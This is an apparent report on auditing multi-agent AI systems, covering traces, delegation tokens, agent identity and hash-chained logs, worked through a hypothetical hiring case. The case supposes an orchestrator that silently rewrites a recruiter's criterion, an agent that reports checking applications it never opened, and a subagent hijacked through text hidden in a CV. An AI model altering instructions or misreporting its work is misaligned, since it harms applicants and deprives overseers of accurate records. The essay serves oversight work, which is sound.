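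A vendor that wants to keep the text can put it directly in the trace, where anyone with access to the trace can read it, or in separate storage, with only a reference in the trace, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026). Greptime, which sells a database for this kind of data, reports that most teams end up using separate storage in production, but gives no figures. Separate storage is the better choice for a hiring system because the vendor can restrict who reads 400 people's applications. But the separate store has its own deletion schedule. If the vendor deletes the text after 30 days and the trace after six months, an investigator who arrives in the third month will find an intact trace whose references point to deleted text.

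OpenTelemetry has not finished the conventions. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, reported in August 2026 that the conventions had moved to their own repository in June, were still marked as in development and had not yet had an official release there. The operations they cover had grown to include planning, which matters for orchestrators. Since names and structures may still change, a vendor that adopts the conventions now should store their version number with each record. Otherwise, a search written in 2028 may miss records from 2026.

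### Four types of record

OpenTelemetry's conventions grew out of performance monitoring, whereas *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) starts from the needs of auditing. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Such drafts are not binding and last six months, and this version, dated May 2026, expired on 19 November. Kuehlewind and Birkholz argue that W3C's format can serve as a basis but needs extending to carry identity, delegation and the state of each agent's permissions, and they propose four types of record.

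- An interaction record captures events that involve the user, such as prompts, answers, approvals and refusals. It also captures dialogue between agents when the system treats that as conversation.
- An action record captures an event such as a database call, at the boundary where it took effect.
- A delegation record captures one party's grant of authority to another, with its scope and limits.
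- An authorization transition record captures a change in permissions over time, for example when a user's approval widens them or they expire.

The run that rejected Applicant 217 might produce the following records, one of each type. All four would carry the same task identifier.

| Type | Step | Parent | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | int-002 | int-001, the recruiter's request | 09:00:06 | Orchestrator to scoring subagent: "Reject any applicant without five years' experience without a break." |
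| Delegation | del-001 | int-002 | 09:00:06 | Orchestrator allows scoring subagent to read applications and write results for this vacancy, until 10:00 |
| Action | act-217 | del-001 | 09:04:31 | Scoring subagent, on behalf of the recruiter, sets application 217 to "rejected" in the applicant database |
| Authorization transition | auth-001 | int-003, the shortlist shown to the recruiter at 09:30:00 | 09:31:30 | Recruiter approves 40 names; the system's permissions now include sending interview invitations |

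The altered criterion is in the interaction record, even though the orchestrator was delegating a task. The draft's sample delegation record has fields only for who delegates, to whom, with what scope and until when, so it has no place for the wording of the task. The draft gives no sample of an interaction record. A vendor could therefore copy the draft's examples, treat only the recruiter's side of the system as "interaction", and fail to record the sentence that explains the rejection. A later version could prevent this by requiring every delegation record to include the text of the instruction or a reference to it.

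### Orchestrator events that ordinary logs miss

Five things that an orchestrator does tend to leave no entry in a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls.

The first event to record is the orchestrator's plan. For this vacancy, the plan might be to extract the details from each CV, score the applications against the experience requirement, rank them and return the top 40. An investigator can partly infer a plan from the order of the calls, but cannot infer any steps that the orchestrator considered and dropped.

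The next item to record is the exact instruction given to each subagent, because even an accurate summary, such as "score for experience", would be useless.

Withheld context is harder to record because withholding it produces no event to log. TinyFish, in a newsletter about a study of failures in multi-agent systems, describes an agent that never told its supervisor what format an interface required for usernames. The supervisor never asked, and a string of logins failed. To tell whether one agent had withheld the requirement or the other had ignored it, someone had to compare the information each agent had with what it passed on. The practical answer is to save the full input to every model call, for the orchestrator as well as the subagents, so that investigators can later work out what was not passed on. In the recruiting case, that would include the recruiter's own words.

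The orchestrator may also edit what a subagent sends back. The scoring subagent might return "rejected: five years in total, interrupted by leave", which the orchestrator shortens to "rejected". The vendor could show that the system had the information to catch the problem only if it had kept both versions.

Retries and discarded results usually disappear because software keeps whichever attempt succeeded. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) describes a system with an append-only log, where software can add entries but not overwrite them, so a retry leaves the failed attempt in place. In Applicant 217's case, the orchestrator may have first run the scoring with the recruiter's criterion, found 95 suitable people when it had planned for 40, discarded the result and tried again with a stricter rule. If so, an investigator with such a log would know why the condition appeared, and Applicant 217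 would have evidence of having passed the first time.

Of these five, only the exact instruction shows the altered criterion in this case. The plan refers to "the experience requirement" without defining it. The context that the subagent never received contains the original criterion, "five years' experience". The edited output is a bare rejection, and any discarded attempt would have used the original criterion. To prove that the criterion changed, an investigator needs to compare the instruction with the recruiter's request, which almost any log already contains.

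### Recording inside the agent, around it or at the tool

A company can get these records from four sources: the agent's own account, the harness, a gateway (a server through which the company routes traffic between agents, models and tools), and the tool that carries out the action.

| Place | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | The agent's stated plan and reasons | Anything the model omits or gets wrong, including actions it reports but never took |
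| Harness | Every instruction, model reply, retry and requested tool call | What the tool did after receiving the call |
| Gateway | Messages that cross it, in one format for many agents | Traffic that takes another route, and calls between agents that run in the same program |
| Tool | The request as it arrived and the change it made | The instruction and reasons behind the request, and anything that never reached the tool |

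Of these places, only the harness reliably captures the altered criterion. A gateway might also capture it if the vendor sends model calls through the gateway, because the model receives the instruction as part of the scoring subagent's input. A gateway that handles only tool calls would miss it.

Who controls each recording point matters as much as what is recorded there. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an early case for activity logs, points out that the company operating an agent can in principle see all the agent's inputs and outputs, while the company behind a tool can see only what concerns its own service. (The paper calls the operating company the deployer. In the AI Act's terms, that company would be the vendor here, not the employer.) The operating company therefore holds the fullest record, but may later have reason to wish it contained less.

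The tool's record is better evidence of what the system did than the agent's account. A model produces its account as it does any other text, by generating something plausible, and it can write that it checked all 400 applications after opening 380. The database makes its entries as it handles each request, so it would show 380. Kuehlewind and Birkholz build their architecture on this difference. The tool or service records the request as observed at its own boundary, not as the agent reported it, so an auditor doesn't have to trust the agent at all. They accept that an agent's record of itself can be useful for monitoring, but not that it can settle a dispute with a third party.

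A request is also different from its result. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) separately records an agent's decision, the call it generates, the dispatch of that call and the change that follows. In tests of whole workflows, an approval had to lead to the protected effect and a rejection had to prevent it. The tests did not count a refusal message or a note of the rejection as a breach, because neither is the protected effect. If the recruiter had removed a candidate from the shortlist, a log entry reading "candidate removed" would show much less than a mail server's record that no invitation went out.

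The tool's record, the database entry for application 217, shows that the application was rejected but not why. If the vendor runs both the database and the orchestrator, their records corroborate each other only weakly. Kuehlewind and Birkholz concede that their design can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or collusion by everyone involved. The vendor should record instructions in the harness and effects at the tool, and link them with the trace identifiers. It can also keep the agent's own explanations as claims to check.

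### Recording whether anyone exercised oversight

All of this concerns software, and the recruiter appears only as the source of a request and a click. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that this omission is serious. Logs usually cover inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors, but in the paper's view many serious failures come from the way people and systems work together, such as a failed handover, confusion over whether the system advises or decides, or a nominal reviewer who never really reviews. The paper calls the missing record the interaction-trace gap, and considers ordinary logs insufficient to comply with Article 12 where people and AI share high-risk work.

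The paper proposes a minimum record with six parts: authority transitions, the system's declared and observed roles, oversight checkpoints, repair episodes, grounding signals and ownership of the final decision. It illustrates them with an invented hiring workflow, so the 90-second approval is a fair test of the proposal.

The authority transitions would show that the decision passed to the recruiter at 09:30:00, when the shortlist appeared, and back to the system at 09:31:30. The oversight checkpoint would contain one approval covering 40 names and, if the vendor chose to include it, the number of applications the recruiter opened. The entry for roles would be awkward for the vendor, because the role declared in its documents might be to help recruiters prepare a shortlist, while the observed role was to reject 360 people whose applications no human had read. There would be no repair episodes,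 since nobody noticed and corrected a misunderstanding. Grounding, a term from studies of conversation, means establishing that both sides understand the same thing. There would be no grounding signal, because the system never showed the recruiter the criterion it was using. The recruiter would own the decision on the 40, but someone would have to decide whose name to enter for the other 360, and it would have been useful to consider that before the system went live.

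The proposal does well on this test. An ordinary entry reading "approved by recruiter" omits nearly everything these six parts record. The six parts don't include the orchestrator's instruction, though, so a vendor would need both them and the trace. Taking only 90 seconds doesn't by itself prove that a recruiter was careless, because they might have read the applications the day before.

Current tools and standards cover parts of this. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites a security standard from OWASP, a software security non-profit, that requires the log to record the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. *Traccia* (2026), which describes a platform built on OpenTelemetry, attaches the reviewer's identity, decision and comments to the trace. But an approval time alone can't show how long the review took. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), which examined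 agents working in code repositories, office software and customer service, found that "checkpoints appear without timing" and that traces suit developers and evaluators best. A vendor can fix the timing problem by recording when the list appeared as well as when the recruiter approved it.

The approval also needs its own entry, because the conversation may not show that it was given. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), a scheme for labelling the steps in agents' traces, put several kinds of customer reply under a single label because the trace often didn't show whether a reply supplied a detail, made a choice or authorised a change. If the recruiter had typed "great, thanks" under the shortlist, an investigator would have trouble telling whether that was an approval.

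Identifying the person who used a system can be difficult. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) followed a company that installed a tracing tool partly to comply with Article 12. The tool let developers follow exactly what the AI had done, but it recorded only which customer organisation was using the system, not which individual. Recording individuals would have meant changing how users log in, and it raised privacy concerns about tracking employees. In the recruitment case, a log like that would show that the employer approved the shortlist, but not which person did.

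It is doubtful that the law already requires these records. Article 12 covers events relevant to risk and monitoring, and reading it to include grounding signals is somewhat of a stretch. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) more cautiously argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, and that the better legal basis for a richer record is Article 14, which requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. A provider can't show that effective oversight was possible unless its records reveal what the overseer could have understood or stopped. This seems the sounder reading. A vendor that keeps only inputs and outputs may comply with Article 12 but have no evidence to give an authority that asks about Article 14.

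### What full logging would cost

The usual objection to recording this much is cost. W3C's *Trace Context* lends this some support, warning that recording information about every request becomes "prohibitively expensive, at load". In the recruitment case, if the system makes 12 model calls for each application, each call involves 6,000 tokens of input and output together, and a token takes up about 4 bytes as plain text, the record for each application comes to about 288 KB of text.

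400 applications × 12 calls × 6,000 tokens × 4 bytes = 115,200,000 bytes, or about 115 MB per vacancy

10 vacancies a day × 115.2 MB × 183 days = about 211 GB over six months

An ordinary laptop could hold that. Even at ten US cents per gigabyte per month, storing the full 211 GB would cost about $21 a month. The model calls cost far more. If the model company charged one dollar per million tokens, the 28.8 million tokens for one vacancy would cost $28.80, while storing their text for six months would cost about seven cents.

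W3C's warning about services under heavy load does not apply to a hiring system. At ten vacancies a day, the system makes 48,000 model calls, or roughly one every two seconds. A busy website may handle thousands of requests in that time.

The real bill would be higher than this estimate. Identifiers, search indexes and backup copies might multiply the volume several times, and monitoring companies often charge much more to take in and index data than storage companies charge to hold it. The estimate also leaves out the original files. If each applicant uploads a 1 MB document, the applications for one vacancy take up 400 MB, more than three times as much as the text of all the model calls. Even ten times the estimate, though, is only about $210 a month for an employer filling ten vacancies a day. A vendor with 1,000 such customers would have a large archive, but could divide its cost among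 them.

Cost is therefore a poor reason for a hiring vendor not to keep the orchestrator's instructions. It is a better reason for a service that handles millions of trivial requests or processes video. Privacy is a more serious objection, since those 211 GB would consist largely of details about people's working lives, repeated many times. The vendor can avoid much of that repetition. The system may send the same CV to a model in several of the 12 calls, but the vendor can store it once and refer to it by an identifier. It can do the same with the instruction to the scoring subagent, which takes up less than a kilobyte in plain text.

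## Identifying each agent and the authority it was given

An investigator has to be able to trust the names in a trace, however complete it is. The applicant database's entry for application 217 shows that the scoring subagent made the change on behalf of the recruiter. The database could record this only because the subagent had its own credentials and proof of whom it was acting for, and many companies' agents have neither.

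### Shared keys and borrowed logins

The quickest way to connect an agent to a database is to give it an API key, a secret string that works like a password for software. If the vendor gives the same key to everything it runs, the log entry reads "recruit-service set application 217 to 'rejected'". The scoring subagent may have made this change, but so may the orchestrator, a nightly clean-up program, or an engineer who copied the key from a configuration file. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that such a key proves nothing about identity, because anyone who obtains it can use it. Companies also often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

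If the agent uses a recruiter's own login, the log falsely records that the recruiter rejected application 217, which looks like evidence against them. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action so that they can't credibly deny it. The recruiter can truthfully say that the software rejected the application. But a recruiter who had personally rejected the applicant for taking parental leave could say the same thing, and an investigator couldn't use the log to tell the two cases apart.

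Both practices seem to be common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a Gravitee survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as identities in their own right, and 45.6% ran them on shared keys. Gravitee sells software for managing agents' connections, so it benefits from alarming figures, but NIST heard similar complaints in public comments and in discussions with industry.

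### Four identities that a log can confuse

A company that gives its agents separate credentials can still identify the wrong thing, because an agent's name can refer to several things. "The scoring subagent" may mean a configured product, one run of that product, the company that runs it or, loosely, the employer that uses it. An investigator needs to identify each of these for a different purpose.

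| Identity | In the recruitment case | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent type | The scoring subagent in a particular version, with its model and standing instructions | Find other vacancies that the same configuration screened |
| Running instance | The run that scored this vacancy from 09:00:06 | Open the right instructions and working text |
| Operator | The vendor | Ask for the logs |
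| Principal | The employer, through the recruiter | Check what authority it gave |

If the vendor's system is scoring applications for 30 vacancies at 09:04 and the log records only the agent type, the investigator can't tell which of 30 runs was involved. The type can also change unnoticed, because an engineer who adds a preference for unbroken employment to the orchestrator's standing instructions may not give the orchestrator a new version number. The vendor can detect such a change by storing a hash of the instructions with the identifier. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and changing the text almost certainly changes the hash. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to hash the model's parameters as well, so that changing the model invalidates the agent's identity. A vendor that rents its model from another company can't do this because it doesn't have the parameters,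 but it can hash everything it wrote itself.

### What researchers proposed to attach to an agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one user's conversation with the system. The identifier would have one part for the system and one for the instance. The company running the system would attach further information, which the paper tentatively suggests could include documentation of the system, a database of incidents involving it, and the identifiers of any instances that created this one or were created by it.

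The links between instances matter most for an orchestrated system. Chan and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that starts subagents at several companies and has them make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each subagent's identifier with the call, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the identifiers might only save time. The benefit could be larger in the recruitment case. The scoring subagent's identifier would link to the orchestrator's, so an employer that didn't know about the orchestrator would learn that it existed and could ask about it.

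An attacker could alter an agent's identifier in transit, create a false one in another company's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Digital signatures make forgery much harder, but Chan and colleagues still advise investigators not to treat an identifier as the sole or conclusive evidence. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

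A record of which agent acted does not show what the agent was allowed to do. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) proposed recording these permissions with three linked tokens. A token is a piece of data, usually signed, that a service checks before accepting a request.

- The user's ID token identifies the person. Websites that let people log in with an account from elsewhere already use these.
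- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities, limitations and relationships to other systems.
- The delegation token, signed by the user, authorises that agent to act for that user. It refers to the other two tokens and sets conditions such as an expiry time. It can also contain limits on the permission, a summary of the agent's goal and an address for audit records.

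For Applicant 217, the goal is the most useful of these fields. If the delegation token contained "five years' experience" as the recruiter typed it, the scoring subagent could receive those words under the recruiter's signature, even if the orchestrator changed them in its own instruction. But the proposal calls for a summary of the goal, and if the orchestrator wrote that summary, the token might also contain the altered criterion.

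Companies have since built more tools for delegating authority to agents than for giving agents identifiers linked to incident histories, probably because delegation can reuse the login systems they already run. The Model Context Protocol now relies on OAuth, the usual standard for letting one service use another on a person's behalf. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines software controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, an operator writes and publishes a card with its agent's name, address, skills and login requirements. The operator can sign the card, but nobody else vouches for its contents.

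Otsuka and colleagues found no single product that covered enrolling an agent, authorising it while it runs and holding it to account. They also note a weakness in the Model Context Protocol. An agent that logs in to a tool server gets access to every tool on it, and its calls contain no reference to the consent that justified them.

### How a token records who is acting for whom

OAuth lets a calendar service, for example, read a traveller's itinerary from an airline without the traveller's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), an internet standard usually called RFC 8693, extends this to services that call other services, and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the service receiving the request can't tell the acting party from the person it acts for. In delegation, the acting party keeps its own identity and openly represents the person. *Identity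 Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends delegation for agents because the token identifies both the user and the agent from the first step.

In the recruitment case, delegation would work like this:

1. The recruiter logs in. The authorisation server, which issues tokens, produces one that identifies the recruiter.
2. The orchestrator sends the server the recruiter's token together with its own. The server returns a new token with the recruiter as the person represented and the orchestrator as the actor.
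3. The scoring subagent exchanges that token, together with its own, for another one. The subagent is now the current actor, and the orchestrator is a prior actor.
4. The subagent presents the latest token to the applicant database, which checks it and carries out the request.

If the orchestrator leaves its own token out of step 2, the server has only the recruiter's identity to put in the new token. The result is impersonation, which is the same problem as the borrowed login.

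A simplified version of the token in step 4 looks like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "vendor-authorisation-server",
  "sub": "recruiter-12",
  "aud": "applicant-database",
  "scope": "applications.read results.write",
  "vacancy": "V-88",
  "exp": "10:00",
  "act": {
    "sub": "scoring-subagent/run-5521",
    "act": {
      "sub": "orchestrator/run-5520"
    }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" (subject) is the person represented, "aud" (audience) is the service meant to accept the token, and "act" (actor) is the party acting. The outermost actor is the current one and the most deeply nested is the earliest, so the chain runs from the recruiter to the orchestrator to the scoring subagent. A real token would give the expiry time as a number of seconds, and the vacancy field is the vendor's own addition. If the employer hosts the applicant database and logs the whole token, the orchestrator is no longer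 hidden from the employer.

The recruiter's original token can also contain a "may_act" field, which identifies in advance who may act for the recruiter. An investigator should look for this field because it may show whether anyone had approved the orchestrator to do so.

The nested names may be wrong. Under the standard, the database must base its decision on the main fields and the current actor, and prior actors are "informational only". The database therefore does not need to check that the orchestrator's name is correct, and a mistake there could go unnoticed until an investigation.

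Authority should also narrow each time it is delegated. The recruiter may be able to open all of the employer's vacancies and send job offers. The orchestrator only needs to read applications and write results for vacancy V-88, the scoring subagent needs the same permissions only until 10:00, and the subagent that extracts data from CVs doesn't need to change results. If someone hijacks the scoring subagent, it can do damage only within that vacancy and for less than an hour.

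RFC 8693 makes this possible but doesn't require it, since Jones only suggests using the scope field and short lifetimes to prevent abuse. A proposed extension, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), would require systems to validate the whole chain and ensure that no agent passes on more permission than it has. Permissions are easy to compare when both tokens use the same vocabulary, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that services often don't share one, and software can't tell whether "results.write" is narrower than another company's "screening.manage".

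### Why several hops are harder than one

Each exchange can lose the identity of someone earlier in the chain. Suppose the vendor's developers let the orchestrator call the scoring subagent with only the orchestrator's own token, because that was easier to build. The subagent's token then has the orchestrator as its subject, and the recruiter no longer appears in the chain, although every token in it is genuine. IETF's *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026), a draft from April, notes that RFC 8693 has no standard way to preserve and validate the path across a series of exchanges. Encrypted connections don't solve this, because each one authenticates only its own two ends.

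Tokens also have to cross company boundaries. If the scoring subagent asks an outside company to verify an applicant's past jobs, that company has no particular reason to trust the vendor's authorisation server and can't tell whether the vendor built the chain honestly. The vendor may not want to reveal how its system is organised or who was using it. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain at the boundary with an opaque identifier that only the sending company can link back to the chain. This protects the recruiter's privacy but hides the orchestrator again, so an investigator who starts at the outside company would need the vendor's help to trace the request any further.

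An agent may still be able to act after its authority has been withdrawn. RFC 8693 treats each token exchange as a one-time event, so cancelling the old token doesn't by default cancel the new one. If the employer withdrew the recruiter's access at 09:02, the scoring subagent's token would still work until 10:00, and the rejection at 09:04:31 would look properly authorised. If tokens lasted one minute and each renewal required a fresh check, the subagent would lose its access by about 09:03, but a half-hour run would need some 30 exchanges. Alternatively, the login service can use the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol to notify other services as soon as it withdraws access. In either case the vendor must log when access was withdrawn, or nobody will be able to tell later that the token was out of date.

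Finally, a subagent may exist for only a few minutes. If Applicant 217 complains seven months later, "run-5521" can be traced to a version, a model and a set of instructions only if the vendor kept a list connecting them. NIST wants agents' credentials to be as short-lived as the agents themselves. That is good security practice, but the record of which agent held each credential has to last much longer. Operators can also run many copies of an agent at once with the same credential, and the log then can't show which copy took an action.

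As of April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues knew of no deployed protocol that could prove which person had authorised which agent to take which action at the third or fourth delegation in a chain. The recruitment case involves only two delegations, both inside the vendor's system, so a careful vendor could probably provide this proof with one authorisation server and the existing standard.

### Workload identity and the unfinished standards

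The chain also depends on proof that each name in it is genuine. In step 3 the scoring subagent presented its own token, and something had to establish that it was entitled to one. Workload identity does this for workloads, which are pieces of running software. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives each workload a name within its company's domain and a short-lived credential to prove it. Before issuing the credential, companion software called SPIRE checks facts about the process, such as the account it runs under and the software image it started from. A rogue program on the same server therefore can't get the subagent's credential just by requesting it.

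WIMSE, an IETF working group, is extending workload identity across different systems. Its proof tokens require an agent to sign each request with a private key, so anyone who copies the token can't use it without the key. Transaction tokens, another IETF project, are meant to carry the user's identity and authorisation details through a chain of internal calls.

Individual engineers have submitted drafts aimed more directly at agents. One, AIMS, combines SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth, and links each agent to a human or corporate owner. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe actors, including their type, across several kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six sets of rules for preserving a chain of actors. They differ in how much of the chain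 they disclose and whether it is only declared or also verified.

| Standard or draft | Status |
|---|---|
| SPIFFE | In production use, for example at the payments company Block |
| RFC 8693 token exchange | Internet standards-track document since 2020 |
| WIMSE | Working-group drafts; the architecture was at draft 07 in May 2026 |
| Transaction tokens | Working-group draft, at 08 in May 2026 |
| OAuth identity chaining across companies | Working-group draft, at 12 in May 2026 |
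| AIMS | Individual draft; its security section still read "TODO Security" in April 2026 |
| Actor profile (McGuinness) | Individual draft; this version expired on 1 November 2026 |
| Actor chains (Prasad and colleagues) | Individual draft of June 2026; this version expires on 17 December |

Anyone can submit an individual draft, and a draft can expire without having been rejected. A vendor building now can rely on SPIFFE and RFC 8693. Waiting for the rest would be unwise, and the vendor can meanwhile store the full delegation chain in its own trace in any format.

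### What NIST has asked and what it has done

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds and documents working examples of security technology, asked for advice on how to identify and authorise AI agents. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), is a draft for comment and imposes no requirements. It proposes demonstrating how companies can apply existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and the Model Context Protocol, to agents inside their own organisations, and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

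The project would link each action to the agent that took it and each agent to the user it represents. It would also track where prompts and input data came from. This tracking is most likely to help Applicant 217, because the orchestrator's prompt to the scoring subagent contained the altered criterion.

Booth and colleagues ask how companies can ensure that agents log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way. They also ask how companies can ensure non-repudiation for an agent's actions and tie those actions back to a human authorisation. Including intent makes the first question harder, because an agent's statement of its intent can be false even if it is protected from alteration.

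NIST has since published a good deal, but not yet the practice guide with worked examples that it calls the project's ultimate deliverable. Galluzzo (2026) reported that NIST had received over 600 formal responses, and still described the demonstration project as planned, in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a conference session on 10 November. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and invites feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the US administration's term for AI.) The August blog post began a series, which Booth (2026) continued on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

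In September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. According to Jadhav (2026) in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, they cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. The guidelines are for federal agencies and cloud providers, but a hiring vendor could use parts of them, particularly those on revocation.

### Registries of agents

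Someone has to verify each agent's identity. Each company can issue credentials to its own agents, as SPIFFE allows, or many companies can share a registry that links each agent's identifier to its operator, its version and perhaps its history.

A shared registry helps most when the investigator is an outsider. If Applicant 217's lawyer had only an identifier from the database entry, they could use the registry to find the vendor even if the employer was unhelpful. The registry could also collect complaints from different employers that the vendor could otherwise keep to itself. Otsuka and colleagues describe TRAIL, a draft specification for a trust registry with separate types of identifier for organisations and agents. They also report a more modest idea from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, which wants each organisation to maintain a registry of trusted agents.

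The privacy objection is that a registry can expose people even if it doesn't name them. Chan and colleagues compare identifiers to the cookies that track people across websites, because services could recognise a long-running agent and learn its user's preferences. Governments could also force operators to reveal who was behind an identifier. Otsuka and colleagues add that each check leaves a record of when it was made and with which verifier. In recruitment, a pattern of checks might reveal a company's unannounced hiring.

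The other worry is concentration of power, since whoever runs the registry can decide which agents other services will accept. People who run their own agents might have to move to a large provider or lose access. Otsuka and colleagues argue that strict requirements favour organisations with the resources to comply, which aren't necessarily the trustworthy ones, and that employees whose agents get blocked will move them to unofficial channels with no logging. Such a move would leave auditors worse off than before. Decentralised identifiers, which no single identity provider issues, avoid only part of the problem, because they still depend on central lists of accepted methods and revoked credentials.

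These objections apply most strongly to a registry of individual runs and users. A registry of operators and agent types could lead the lawyer to the vendor without containing anything about the recruiter or the vacancy. The vendor would keep the records of individual runs. The EU database of high-risk systems is closer to this second kind of registry, since the AI Act requires providers to register systems, not each run of a subagent. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with identifiers, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people, and would let agents without identifiers continue to use services.

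### Valid tokens and an altered criterion

Suppose the vendor did all of this well. The orchestrator and the scoring subagent each have their own credentials, the token identifies both of them and the recruiter, authority narrows at each step, and nobody has revoked anything. At 09:04:31 the database checks the token's signature, expiry time, audience and scope, finds them all in order, and marks application 217 as rejected.

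The token gave permission to write results for vacancy V-88, which covers a rejection for an interrupted career as well as one for too little experience. Otsuka and colleagues describe this as authenticating the container of an agent's identity, such as a token or certificate, without authenticating the model, the instructions or the intent. If an applicant had taken control of the scoring subagent with text hidden in a CV, the subagent's credentials would still have passed the same checks.

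The chain makes it unlikely that an engineer with a shared key rejected the application. It also identifies the orchestrator run that called the subagent, so the investigator knows which instructions to read. But the token would look the same whether "without a break" came from the model, the standing instructions or a stored preference. A hash of the standing instructions could reveal an engineer's edit, but it wouldn't show whether the phrase came from the model or a stored preference.

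The vendor could try to write the criterion into the permission. South and colleagues recommend using structured rules to control which resources an agent can reach, because databases and folders are easy to list. They find such rules less suitable for open-ended tasks, and they consider limits written in ordinary language too unreliable to use alone. Enforcing "apply only the recruiter's criteria" would require judging whether "five years' experience without a break" is a fair reading of "five years' experience", which an authorisation server can't do. The recruiter had authority to request the screening, the orchestrator had authority to instruct the subagent, and the subagent had authority to reject applicants. Any explanation of why the criterion changed has to come from the orchestrator's instructions, memory and working text, if the vendor kept them.

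## Keeping the record intact, complete and lawful to hold

Suppose the vendor did keep the orchestrator's instructions, and they contain the words "without a break". Applicant 217's lawyer will ask whether anyone has edited the file since the complaint and whether anything is missing. The other 399 applicants might reasonably ask why the vendor still has their CVs. A company has to solve these problems separately. A log can be free of tampering and still have gaps, and filling the gaps usually means holding more personal data.

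### How a hash chain exposes an altered entry

In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. This example has three entries, with invented four-character hashes (real ones often have 64 characters).

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recruiter asks for "five years' experience" | none | a41c |
| 2 | Orchestrator to scoring subagent: "Reject any applicant without five years' experience without a break." | a41c | 7e09 |
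| 3 | Scoring subagent sets application 217 to "rejected" | 7e09 | c5d2 |

Now an engineer at the vendor deletes "without a break" from entry 2.

1. The hash of entry 2 changes from 7e09 to, say, 1b88.
2. Entry 3 still contains 7e09, so anyone who recomputes the hashes finds a mismatch.
3. To hide the edit, the engineer writes 1b88 into entry 3. This changes entry 3's own hash, which breaks the link to entry 4, and so on to the end of the log.

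A program can quickly rewrite the whole chain, so a chain that never leaves the vendor's servers is weak evidence that the vendor hasn't altered the records. It becomes useful once someone else holds one of the hashes. If the vendor had emailed c5d2 to the employer that morning, the vendor could not later produce an altered version of these entries that still ended in c5d2.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before it, on a simulated log of 10,000 events. They edited and deleted events at ten positions, and the chain alone exposed the tampering at nine of them. It missed tampering with the last event because no later entry contained that event's hash. Sealing every 100 events under a joint hash detected this as well. Neither method detected a fork, in which a company keeps two internally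 consistent versions of the log and shows them to different people. To detect a fork, the verifier had to compare the log with hashes already published on a blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events.

A blockchain helps most when the parties have not agreed on a third party they all trust. The vendor and the employer already have a contract, and they can name a trusted third party in it. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that this may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain.

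### What signatures, timestamps, transparency logs and attestation add

| Method | What it adds | What the vendor could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Evidence of whose key signed the entry | Sign a rewritten entry with the same key |
| Outside timestamp | An outside authority's signed confirmation that the entry's hash existed by a certain time | Get stamps for two versions and later show the more convenient one |
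| Transparency log | One sequence of entries, the same for everyone with access | Leave an entry out |
| Remote attestation | Evidence of which software produced the entry | Route an action around that software |

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is the internet standard for transparency logs, described in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues. The vendor signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its own admission rules, adds the statement to a log that nobody can edit or reorder unnoticed, and returns a signed receipt. Anyone with the receipt can check it without contacting the service. For sensitive material, the vendor can submit only a hash and keep the text itself. The vendor could register one hash per vacancy and give the employer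 the receipt.

The standard dates from June 2026 and takes its use cases from software supply chains. In late November, the working group's document list, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, included more than a dozen proposals for applying the standard to AI agents. All came from individuals, and the group had adopted none. A vendor can therefore use SCITT now, but must choose its own format for agents' records.

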